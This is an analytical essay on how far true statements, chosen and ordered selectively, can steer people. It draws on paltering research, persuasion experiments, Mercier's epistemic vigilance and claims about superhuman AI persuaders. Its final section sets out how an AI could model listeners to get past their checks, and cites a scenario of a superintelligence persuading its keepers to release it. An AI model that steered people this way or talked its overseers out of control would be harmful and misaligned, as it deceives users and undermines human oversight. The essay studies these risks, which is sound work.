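# Whether human vigilance limits how far true statements can steer people

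## What it means to steer someone with true statements

Truthful selection means influencing someone by choosing which true statements to make, in what order and in what words, without saying anything false. Estate agents, barristers, charities and job applicants all do it. How far it can steer a listener matters more now that conversational AI can argue a case at length with anyone who uses it, and may one day predict how each listener will react.

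Suppose an adviser wants a listener to accept a job offer but will not lie. The adviser knows twenty facts about the job, and the listener knows none of them yet. Ten favour accepting. For example, the salary is 15 per cent more than the listener earns now, the firm pays for training, and former staff speak well of the manager. The other ten weigh against accepting, such as the seventy-minute journey each way, the departure of the last two people in the post within a year, and evening work during the spring rush.

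Leaving things out is the most obvious way to steer someone with true statements, but there are many others. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) distinguishes five choices open to a truthful communicator and gives a way of scoring each. It is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for AI language models that summarise evidence for someone with a decision to make. Each of its 160 cases has six facts, three for and three against, which the researchers stipulate as true. A model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another in the role of, say, an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more sign-ups. Because both summaries start from the same six facts, the researchers can attribute a difference in slant to the change of role.

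The same scores apply to the job offer. Selection is the share of the good points that the adviser mentions minus the share of the bad points. An adviser who mentions nine of the ten good points and three of the ten bad ones scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, while an even-handed adviser scores zero. Emphasis is the difference between the words spent on each side, divided by the total, so 180 words on the good points and 60 on the bad gives (180 − 60) / 240 = 0.5. Ordering depends on which comes first in each pairing of a good point with a bad one. Nine good points and three bad ones make 27 pairs, and the good point comes first in all of them if the adviser leaves the bad points until the end.

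Specificity is how precisely numbers are given. "Seventy minutes each way" can become "a bit of a commute", which is still true. Framing is how the remaining facts are worded. In one of the benchmark's cases, a health plan caps a family's yearly costs at $8,900, and a model instructed to boost enrolment wrote "just $8,900", which keeps the figure but makes it sound like a bargain.

An adviser could order, pad, blur and colour the facts in these ways and still mention all twenty, so a listener who checked only for completeness would find nothing missing.

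### Lying, paltering and honest steering

None of this is lying in the strict sense. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) say a full-blown lie has three parts: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener believes, or is likely to believe, something false. If the adviser claims that nobody has left the post in five years, all three are present.

Suppose instead that the listener asks why the post is vacant, and the adviser answers that the last person got a promotion at a bigger firm. This is true, but it leads the listener to picture a job that launches careers, which is not what two departures in two years suggest. The adviser still intends to deceive, and the listener still forms a false belief, but nothing the adviser said is false. This is paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Schauer and Zeckhauser give an everyday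 example of a man whose friends know that he makes furniture. When a friend admires the shop-bought desk in his office, he says "thank you", which lets the friend think he made it.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from lying by commission and lying by omission. In its example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate, Claire, and is negotiating terms with her. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, and Claire will probably conclude that she has rivals. Claiming to have three other people ready for the post would be lying by commission. If Claire remarked that there must be plenty of other good candidates and the recruiter kept quiet, that would be lying by omission. Paltering can create the mistaken belief with true statements, so it doesn't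 depend, as omission does, on the listener already holding that belief or failing to ask the right question.

Suppose instead that the job really is the better choice for this listener, meaning that someone who knew all twenty facts and weighed them carefully would take it. The adviser still mentions nine good points and three bad ones, and the listener rightly accepts. The adviser has steered the listener, perhaps quite hard, towards a true conclusion. Schauer and Zeckhauser set aside cases in which the listener ends up with no false belief, because they are interested in deception. Such cases still bear on how far true statements can move people, because the techniques are identical and a listener who can be steered to the right answer this way may be just as easy to steer to the wrong one. Truthful selection therefore includes both paltering and honest steering.

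Both can happen in a single conversation. A listener might reach the right verdict on the job but have the wrong idea of the commute. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) call the truth of each separate claim "local" and the truth of the conclusion those claims support "global". A truth constraint, a rule that a persuader may use only accurate statements, mainly governs local truth, so a persuader can fully obey it and still argue for something false.

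A summary can also persuade without misleading, and Giannouris and colleagues asked about the two separately when they checked their scores. They showed human readers pairs of summaries along with the complete set of facts. They asked which summary would make a reasonable person more likely to do what the institution wanted, and then which one left a more favourable impression than the full evidence warrants.

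### What a superhuman predictor would add

The adviser in the example knows a lot about the job but has to guess how the listener will react to the facts about it. The training budget might impress this person or sound like more homework, and seventy minutes on a train might seem like a misery or a chance to read. Human persuaders base these guesses on experience and a few minutes' acquaintance, and they often guess wrong.

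A superhuman predictor is an AI system that forecasts how a given person will respond to a given message better than any human could. A hypothetical system of this kind would draft many accurate versions of the advice, forecast the listener's opinion after each one, and send the version with the highest forecast. One listener would hear mostly about money and the next mostly about the manager. The system has no facts that the human adviser lacks, but it can better predict which facts will move each listener.

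Steering someone with true statements is, in one respect, ordinary communication done with better information. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that it is in the communicator's interest to choose whatever information is most likely to produce the intended effect, whether or not it is true, while the listener wants information that is true and relevant. A predictor that keeps to the truth has the same aim as that communicator but fewer messages to choose from, though there may still be many. Schauer and Zeckhauser observe that there may be only one way, or a few, to lie about a given proposition, but many ways to palter about it.

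A persuader who can predict how a listener will respond can choose the most effective message available, but that message may still fail. If the listener has promised a sick parent not to change jobs this year, even a persuader with perfect predictions will find that every version of the advice to change jobs fails.

Some cognitive scientists argue that people have evolved to check what they hear against what they know, weigh the arguments for it and judge the speaker. In their view, these checks, known as epistemic vigilance, limit what any communicator can achieve. Others fear that a superhuman predictor could find, for each listener, true statements that pass all these checks and lead to almost any conclusion the persuader chooses.

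The disagreement is about a ceiling, meaning the largest change in belief or behaviour that any persuader could produce under stated conditions. Costello and colleagues raise a milder concern, that AI models could palter (mislead with true statements) at scale. The models would have a vast stock of convenient truths to draw on, and fact-checkers would have nothing to flag because each claim would be technically accurate. One can take this concern seriously without believing that people can be led to believe or do anything.

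### Three senses of "how far"

Suppose the listener is doubtful at first and rates the case for accepting the job at 40 out of 100. After half an hour with the adviser, the rating is 65. The employer wants an answer in ten days, and in that time the listener thinks it over, talks to a partner and tries the train. By the tenth day the rating has fallen to 48. The listener then either signs the contract or turns it down.

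The adviser moved this person's belief by 25 points in one conversation, and eight points of that shift lasted. Neither number settles whether behaviour follows, which here means whether the person signs. Someone whose belief is at 65 may decline because their partner objects, and someone at 48 may sign because the rent is due. Which sense of steering matters depends on what the persuader wants. A salesman with the form already on the table needs the belief to last only about a minute, so the immediate shift matters more to him than the lasting one.

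Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured all three. They asked people for their opinions on policy questions immediately after a conversation and again months later. In a separate experiment, they gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They ran that experiment partly because effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The money was real, but donating up to £1 is a much smaller step than taking a new job. Costello and colleagues measured intention rather than action, by having participants write an imaginary social-media post and rate how likely they would be to share it.

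### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with a similar design. In the version that Hackenburg and colleagues used for political opinions, each participant first rates their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, measured as the average of three questions. Software then randomly assigns participants to one of two groups. One group talks with a persuader, human or AI, who argues for the stance over two to ten text exchanges. The control group chats with an AI about a neutral, nonpolitical topic. Everyone then rates the stance again.

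The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation, in percentage points (pp). An earlier paper by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), defines it the same way. In an invented example, if both groups start at 50 and the persuaded group finishes at 63 while the control group finishes at 52, the effect is 11 pp. This is a distance on the rating scale, not the percentage of people who changed their minds.

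Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else that could affect the answer, such as stubbornness, schooling and what they had read that morning. The control group accounts for drift, since people asked the same question twice seldom give exactly the same number. It helps less with politeness, because a participant who has just heard an argument may move the slider to please the persuader or the researchers, and someone who spent the time on a neutral topic feels no such pull. A later follow-up helps with this, because an effect that persists for months is, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, hard to explain as people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

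Some studies measure persuasion without using a neutral conversation for comparison. Costello and colleagues assigned participants to an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, and measured how far each person's belief moved from its starting point. They relied on earlier work with the same procedure, in which people who talked about something unrelated barely moved. They also kept only participants who began between 25 and 75, because these people were unsure and had room to move in both directions. Results from this design therefore describe undecided people and may not apply well to someone who starts at 3.

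The same average effect can come from very different individual responses. Suppose a hundred listeners all start at 50 and the average rises by 10 pp. Every listener may have moved to 60 and now lean slightly towards the job, or eighty may have stayed at 50 while twenty moved to 100 and are now certain that they should take it. The average also rises by 10 pp if half the listeners rise by 30 and the other half, irritated, fall by 10.

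Researchers therefore look at the whole spread of changes. Costello and colleagues plot, for each size of shift, the share of participants who moved at least that far. This doesn't show how far a conversation moved any one person, because nobody can observe what that person would have said after a different conversation, and some large jumps are just noise or a change of mood. A randomised experiment can, however, show whether large jumps are more common in one group than in another.

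The spread in effects across listeners also affects how much a persuader could gain by predicting each listener's response. Suppose a true statement about salary moves half the listeners by 20 percentage points and the other half not at all, while a true statement about the manager moves only that other half, also by 20 points. Sending either statement to everyone has an average effect of 10 points. A persuader who knew which statement worked on each listener could raise the average to 20. An average effect therefore measures what the tested persuader achieved with the tested messages, and the most a persuader could achieve may be much higher.

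## The case that vigilance limits every communicator

People learn most of what they know from others, some of whom have reasons to mislead them. Sperber and colleagues argue that relying on one another's word would have been too risky for humans without a way to sort good information from bad, and that this ability evolved alongside communication. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the CNRS in Paris and one of Sperber's co-authors, has since worked out what this implies for persuasion. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) challenges a tradition, running from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology, that portrays people as far too ready to accept messages that harm them. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) extends the argument to advertisers, preachers and propagandists, who in his view rarely change many minds.

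Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a lot of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People don't fear collisions because they pay a little attention to where others are going, and more when someone lurches towards them.

### Four checks on one message

An adviser who wants a listener to take a job might say, "People in this post usually get promoted within two years." According to Sperber and Mercier, whether the listener believes this depends on how plausible it is, the arguments for it, and the adviser's competence and goodwill.

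A listener who has worked in the trade for a decade, and has seen promotions take five years, will doubt the claim at once. Someone from a fast-growing firm may find it unremarkable. Mercier called this plausibility checking the most basic of the mechanisms when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He pointed out that you have to recall what you know about elephants and gardens to understand the statement that there is an elephant in your back garden, and then the clash is hard to miss. Sperber and colleagues likewise argue that checking a sentence against relevant beliefs takes little extra effort, because understanding it already calls them up. But the listener compares the sentence only with those few beliefs, and may not think of something they know that would settle the matter.

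When an adviser's claim clashes with what a listener believes, the listener's response depends on how confident they are in the adviser and in their own belief. A listener who thinks little of the adviser discards the claim. One who respects the adviser and had only a vague idea of how long promotions take adopts the new figure. A listener who is confident in both has to choose what to give up, which usually takes conscious thought.

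An adviser who meets doubt can offer reasons, such as that the firm opened three offices last year and fills its senior posts from inside. If the listener already knows these facts, or accepts them more readily than the claim about promotions, insisting that promotion takes five years becomes awkward. A weak reason, such as that everyone there is very ambitious, doesn't reduce the doubt. Sperber and colleagues think that reasoning exists largely so that speakers can find convincing arguments and listeners can judge whether those arguments are good enough.

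Mercier thinks argument produces the most dramatic changes of mind. In laboratory studies, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a small logical or mathematical problem give it up quite easily when someone shows them why it is wrong. His favourite example is Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert, who by his account quickly abandoned their search for logical foundations for mathematics after reading Kurt Gödel's proof that it could not succeed. But mathematics is about the most favourable case there could be, because a reader can check a proof line by line, which nobody can do with the case for a job offer.

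The listener also considers how the adviser would know. They give more weight to someone who has seen the firm's personnel records than to someone who once met a former employee, and Mercier thinks people are good at keeping track of such differences. When people have no cues to go on, they stay closer to their own view. In experiments where people estimate a quantity such as the length of the Nile and then see another person's guess, they move on average a third of the way towards it. At that rate, a listener who thought promotions took five years and heard "two" from a stranger would settle on four. If the listener and the stranger can talk and explain how they know, the better informed one gains influence.

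An adviser may know the truth and have a reason to hide it, so the listener needs to judge goodwill as well as competence. A claim that a job is good carries less weight from someone the employer pays for each recruit than from an old friend who will hear about it for years if the job goes badly. Mercier distinguishes between what a speaker stands to gain from a single message and the speaker's longer-term stake in the listener's welfare. He says people should not believe even a brother when playing poker against him, since he can gain by bluffing.

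People are much worse at judging goodwill from a speaker's face or manner. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so people form these impressions almost instantly, whether or not they are accurate. Sperber and colleagues also review research showing that people struggle to detect lies from behaviour, even when the liar is three years old. People therefore judge goodwill best when the speaker's interests are obvious.

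Neither Sperber nor Mercier offers a formula for combining the checks, but invented numbers can illustrate how they might combine. The listener starts by giving the promotion claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. A paid adviser would be almost as ready to make the claim if it were false, so hearing it from one multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the listener's confidence to 27 per cent. If the facts about new offices and internal hiring are three times as likely at a firm that promotes quickly as at one that doesn't, accepting them raises it to 53 per cent. A former holder of the post with nothing to gain might be twelve times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false, and that person's word alone would raise the listener's confidence from 20 to 75 per cent.

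### Why openness needs checks

Mercier takes his evolutionary argument from work by the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit on average. If listening did receivers more harm than good, natural selection would favour those who ignored the signals, much as animals that live in dark caves tend to lose their sight.

Checking messages keeps communication going by letting people benefit from listening to less reliable sources. Let *p* be the share of messages that help the receiver, *b* the average gain from a helpful message and *c* the average loss from a harmful one. Believing every message benefits the receiver on average only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*. If *c* is ten times *b*, *p* has to be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A receiver who can spot and reject half of the harmful messages, without rejecting any helpful ones,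 halves the expected loss and benefits once *p* passes 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

Shared interests are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for communication. Some gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs, which a sick or lame gazelle could not do. The dogs want to eat the gazelle, but both sides gain if the display persuades the dogs to skip a hopeless chase. A mother and her unborn child share far more interests, but the foetus has no honest way to signal how much food it needs. According to Mercier, each produces large amounts of hormones to shift the food supply in its own favour, and the foetus ends up with about as much as it would have got without them.

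Mercier thinks early humans accepted very little of what others told them, and accepted more as they got better at checking it. He now prefers the term "open vigilance" for this reason. On the opposing "arms race" account, early humans believed whatever they heard and slowly developed defences after liars exploited them. Mercier's argument starts from chimpanzees, which generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they live among others they have little reason to trust. If the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans was similar, the human line began with sceptics. He admits that nobody knows exactly how our ancestors communicated, so this starting point is an extrapolation from living apes.

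Mercier argues that people who can't check a claim reject it by default. He says that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, and he cites the Korean War, when captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, but converted almost nobody. If he is right, even a very capable persuader would have to satisfy people's checks, because disabling them would leave listeners who accept nothing. If people were instead gullible by default, with vigilance added later, a persuader might get past that vigilance by tiring or confusing them.

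Studies of children give the theory some independent support. According to Sperber and colleagues, 16-month-old infants notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. These findings suggest that vigilance starts early, but they can't show how much of it is inherited and how much is learned.

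Mercier also expects people to err towards believing too little. People see the harm from misplaced trust right away, but they don't see the benefits they miss through misplaced distrust. If you refuse to lend a neighbour your drill, you never find out that the neighbour would have returned it and lent you a ladder next spring. People who distrust also miss the chance to learn. Harkness (2020), writing about Mercier's book, highlights a finding by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi that the most trusting participants in his experiments were also the best at telling whom to trust. Mercier sees popular falsehoods as cases of too little trust as well, because someone who refuses a vaccine or thinks an election was stolen has usually heard the accurate version and rejected it.

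### How campaigns and canvassers fare

If Mercier is right, mass persuasion should mostly fail. An advertisement is too short for a long argument, its sponsor has an obvious interest, and viewers know little about the sponsor's competence, so they will mostly accept what already fits their beliefs.

Elections provide a good test because campaigns spend heavily and researchers can randomise who hears from them. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, gathered 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising by American campaigns. Nearly all compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. The table gives the average effect on support for the campaign's side and the range in which the true average plausibly lies.

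| Type of election and timing | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

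The best guess is that campaign contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Earlier contact seems to work at first, but the effect fades. Kalla and Broockman call the initial effect clearly positive, but the confidence interval includes zero unless they leave out one study that tried seven kinds of advertising with little success. The result for primaries is just as uncertain, while the result for ballot measures, where the options have no party label, is solid.

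Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies of their own with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door, and the average effect was again zero. The canvassers asked each voter which issue mattered most to them and talked about the candidates' records on it, so the message was at least roughly tailored to the person.

They explain the null result by saying that voters have absorbed all the information they want to keep by the end of a general election, and that most vote by party label anyway. This fits with plausibility checking, since a Democrat would judge a leaflet praising a Republican against everything they already believe about Republicans. But it also fits with voters not caring, so the null result is stronger evidence that voters are hard to sway than that vigilance is the reason.

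Some campaigns did better by finding the voters they could persuade. In a brief on the same research, Kalla and Broockman report that Working America ran experiments early in the season to learn which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on those groups. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Such groups turned up only in some elections. Where they did, a better-informed persuader could move some voters even though the average effect was near zero.

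Television advertisements show less variation of this kind. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they randomly assigned a fresh sample of Americans to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, a little over 1 per cent of the scale's length. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

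An average like this could hide large effects in opposite directions, and Coppock and colleagues designed the study to check for them. The effect varied little with the viewer's party, whether the advertisement attacked or praised, or how close the election was. The *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives the largest estimate for any advertisement in any week as 0.43 points. Much of that is probably chance, because the researchers put the typical spread of the true effects at only 0.07 points. However, they did not test whether the effect depended on personality or moral outlook, and they measured the effect of one more advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) looked at actual vote shares by precinct after a set of advertisements had appeared on screens more than 1.1 million times, and also found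 a small effect.

Short films and leaflets differ greatly from half an hour of argument with someone who answers back. Conversational AI has changed people's opinions more than these campaigns did, and human conversation can too. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied canvassers in Miami who were trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The researchers recruited 1,825 voters through a survey that seemed unrelated, and randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. They compared the two groups among the 501 people who came to the door, so that willingness to talk to strangers could not explain the result.

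The canvassers argued very little. They told voters that they might have to vote on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, asked for their views, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to recall being judged for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel something similar. After about ten minutes of conversation, these voters rated their warmth towards transgender people about 10 points higher than the recycling group did on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. They remained more accepting than the recycling group three months later.

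Support for the law did not differ between the groups at first. A gap of 0.36 points, on a scale from −3 to +3, appeared at six weeks, when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They then showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained. By three months the advertisement's effect had worn off, and the gap was still 0.30 points. The evidence for the last two gaps is weaker than for the change in warmth, because they reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-sided test.

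This result is compatible with Mercier's view. Listeners supplied the premises from their own memories, so plausibility checking gave them nothing to reject, and a canvasser who presents both sides gives some evidence of good faith. Broockman and Kalla can't say which part of the conversation caused the change. But ten minutes with a stranger produced a lasting change on a subject where prejudice is strong, so any limit vigilance sets on persuasion is not always low.

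### What this implies for a persuader who tells only truths

Listeners usually can't tell directly whether a statement is true, so the four checks test for things that tend to go with truth. A true statement that surprises the listener therefore meets the same resistance as an equally surprising lie. If the commute really takes only twenty minutes by a new line, the adviser may have trouble convincing a listener who has never heard of the line.

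The truthful adviser does have an advantage later. A listener who tries the new line will find that it takes twenty minutes, and will be readier to believe the adviser next time. A lie, if discovered, risks making the listener less ready to believe. Sperber and colleagues remark in a footnote that when true and false information would serve a speaker equally well, the truth may be preferable because it is easier to manage.

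If the adviser simply announces a conclusion that the listener thinks is false, it will fail the listener's plausibility check. The adviser has to find facts that the listener already believes, or will accept on the adviser's word, and that together make the conclusion hard to reject. Whether the adviser can do this depends on the facts and on the listener. If the listener has no strong views about the job, the adviser can build several persuasive arguments from the facts in its favour. For the listener who made a promise to a sick parent, there may be no argument that works, and in this sense vigilance limits every communicator.

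The checks protect the listener much less against selection itself. Each of the adviser's nine good points is plausible and true, the adviser is in a position to know, and the argument from those points to the conclusion may be sound as far as it goes. The listener could still become wary by doubting the adviser's goodwill, suspecting that somebody paid to recruit has probably left something out, or by recalling something that counts against the job. But the adviser can influence whether the listener recalls it. Sperber and colleagues describe reminding listeners of beliefs that favour a claim as an ordinary way to convince them, and a conversation that stays on salary and training gives the listener little cause to think about the spring rush.

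Vigilance therefore predicts small shifts when people hold firm, well-connected beliefs and can see the speaker's interest, and larger shifts when the subject is unfamiliar and they trust the speaker. The evolutionary argument doesn't establish whether the maximum shift on a given question is 5 percentage points or 50.

### Objections and replies

#### The modern world is not the one in which vigilance evolved

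People evolved among a few familiar speakers whom they would meet again. They now hear from thousands of strangers, some of whom have extensively researched how to persuade them. Wiblin made this point to Mercier by comparing it to food, saying that human taste was a good guide to diet until companies hired scientists to design nacho-cheese crisps.

Mercier agrees that there is a mismatch but thinks the damage is modest. He says that even overweight people, surrounded by cheap calories, miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent. Similarly, people sometimes accept bad information but more often reject good information. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a daily surplus of 10 per cent is how people become overweight, and a slight slant in what someone hears every day could add up too.

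Sperber and colleagues think vigilance is mainly geared to face-to-face talk and works poorly on information that spreads through a whole population. For example, ten people who repeat a rumour sound like ten witnesses, though they may all have heard it from the same source. They concede that vigilance does not stop mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from taking over entire societies. A private conversation with a persuader is closer to the setting for which they think vigilance evolved, if the listener can learn as much about the speaker as people could in a small community.

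#### Receivers can gain on average and still believe falsehoods

The stability argument concerns the average over all messages. In the earlier example, where a harmful message does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, 95 good messages and five harmful ones leave even a completely credulous listener 95 − 50 = 45 units ahead. Natural selection would not work against such listening, even though one message in twenty could do serious damage. Selection also depends on survival and reproduction, which a false belief need not harm.

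Mercier answers by distinguishing intuitive from reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of you, come from perception or simple testimony and guide action directly. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently while doing little about them. An employee who has watched the boss shred documents keeps quiet out of fear, whereas someone who says that the CIA carried out the September 11 attacks will announce it in public, apparently without fearing that the agency will retaliate. Mercier thinks people check reflective beliefs less carefully because mistakes do them little harm and holding the belief may even win them friends.

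He also argues that many harmful errors owe little to persuasion. Bloodletting, for example, seems to spread because letting something bad out of a sick body feels right. Doctors in Europe bled their patients for centuries, apparently on the authority of the ancient physician Galen, but perhaps a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most without having heard of him.

This is a good defence of the claim that people aren't fools about their own interests, but it gives less reason to think they can resist a persuader. A vote or a shared post has almost no personal consequences for the individual, and Mercier expects vigilance to relax in such cases. He also accepts that false reflective beliefs can have dramatic social consequences when enough people hold them. Bloodletting shows that a wrong conclusion can easily pass the plausibility check if it matches an intuition.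 A persuader who knew which wrong conclusions came naturally to a listener would need only a few true statements to encourage them.

#### Deception works more often than Mercier allows

People's poor record at spotting lies supports this objection, and critics of Mercier have found further support in his own examples. *Not Born Yesterday* says some advertising works because brands of toothpaste or milk are nearly identical, so shoppers lose nothing by choosing the one with a pleasant advertisement or a better place on the shelf. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that this isn't gullibility, but points out that others can use small cues to manipulate or deceive people who respond to them.

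Mercier answers that vigilance rises with the stakes, and that people stop trusting liars they deal with repeatedly. Sperber and colleagues add that most communication is honest partly because listeners' vigilance means that dishonesty often isn't worthwhile. If so, the rarity of successful fraud in everyday life is evidence that these checks work.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are a harder case for this view. An experimenter in a white coat told participants at Yale to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the usual account, about 60 per cent continued to the end. Mercier and Wiblin point out that many participants suspected a trick, and that only about a quarter of those who suspected nothing continued to the end. The experimenter also had to argue that the research was important, because participants tended to refuse plain orders. Wiblin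 adds that they were in a sense right to trust Yale, since nobody was harmed.

All of that counts against blind obedience. But the participants who believed the shocks were real had been deceived by a setup staged to show the signs of competence and good purpose that normally deserve trust. People can rely on such signs to judge speakers only when the signs are hard to fake.

#### People believe first and check later

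The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people automatically accept a statement when they hear it and need a separate step to reject it. Participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the researchers distracted them during the signal. If belief comes first, distraction should make people more likely to remember false statements as true, and participants tended to do so. The communication researcher Timothy Levine makes a related argument in his truth-default theory. He argues that people presume others are honest until something prompts suspicion, and that this serves them well because most people are honest most of the time.

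Sperber and colleagues reply that participants in Gilbert's experiment had no reason to care whether the statements were true. They could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so checking would have been wasted effort. When other researchers repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who believe by default could recognise when to become suspicious without already monitoring for reasons to be. Levine could accept some low-level monitoring and keep most of his theory, so the two sides disagree mainly about how alert people are when nothing seems wrong.

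That disagreement matters a lot for lies but less for truthful selection. A listener who accepts the adviser's nine good points by default ends up with the same nine beliefs as one who checks them all and finds them accurate. The careful listener does better only by also asking why the adviser chose those points.

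## The case that a superhuman predictor could escape the limit

An adviser who says only things that pass the listener's checks still has to guess which of them will persuade that listener. An AI that was better at predicting the listener's reactions would guess wrong less often. Some people who study or build AI think this could make it a far better persuader than any human, though they disagree widely about what it could achieve.

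### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that a superhuman predictor could lead nearly anyone to believe nearly anything. The weak claim is that it could change enough people's beliefs by enough to matter, for example by deciding a close election. This can be true even if many people would never change their minds.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, comes close to the strong claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He expects much more powerful models, present in people's daily lives and influencing them over months or years, to be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". His evidence is that some users already take chatbots as girlfriends or develop delusions while talking to them. These cases suggest that chatbots can affect some people strongly, but a persuader would also have to choose the effect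 in advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including social skills. He thought it might persuade people to change their behaviour, or even persuade its keepers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited role-plays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but their transcripts are unpublished. A superintelligence is by definition a better persuader than any human, but a definition can't establish how much more it could get people to do.

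Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, an ability qualifies only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so the AI would have to be more persuasive than every advertiser, political party and church put together. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since an elephant has a much bigger brain but mice don't do what it wants.

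Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. There is an evolutionary reason to expect the opposite order. For as long as humans have had language, people who could persuade others probably gained allies and mates by it, whereas being able to prove theorems rarely led anyone to have more children. If natural selection has already made humans very good at persuasion, it may be harder for AI to surpass them at persuasion than at mathematics, where AI can also check its answers.

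But natural selection favoured persuaders who did well among a few hundred acquaintances, and none of them had an accurate record of what had worked on thousands of strangers. Selection also acted on listeners, so people may be excellent persuaders by human standards and still have a lot of room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat expert human persuaders in written conversation, which suggests that the experts were not at the ceiling. However, writing deprived the experts of voice, face and presence, which natural selection had longer to shape.

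Altman described a different worry in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. He said that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, the model might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

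Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, defends something closer to the weak claim. He expects persuasion tools and the defences against them to improve gradually together, so that people's collective ability to work out what is true gets worse, but not massively. He thinks even a small advantage is worth a lot, such as a tool that makes ideas spread 10 per cent faster or one that makes requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed.

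The 10 per cent figure matters more than it seems to because its effect compounds. If each person who hears an idea passes it on to one other person on average, the audience stays the same size from one round to the next. If each passes it on to 1.1 people, the audience after 25 rounds is nearly eleven times as large as at the start. The effect of the 30 per cent figure does not compound. It raises a request's success rate from 10 in 100 to 13 in 100, which helps anyone who makes a million requests but is almost no use to someone who needs one particular person to agree.

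### From true statements to any conclusion

None of these writers limits the AI to true statements. The case that even a truthful persuader could steer people almost anywhere rests on five premises:

1. On most questions there is a vast stock of true statements, and it contains support for many different conclusions.
2. What people believe depends on which of these statements they hear, and in what order.
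3. Epistemic vigilance works in regular ways, so an AI can model it.
4. An AI with a good model of a listener can try many messages on the model before sending one.
5. A message made up of true statements survives fact-checking.

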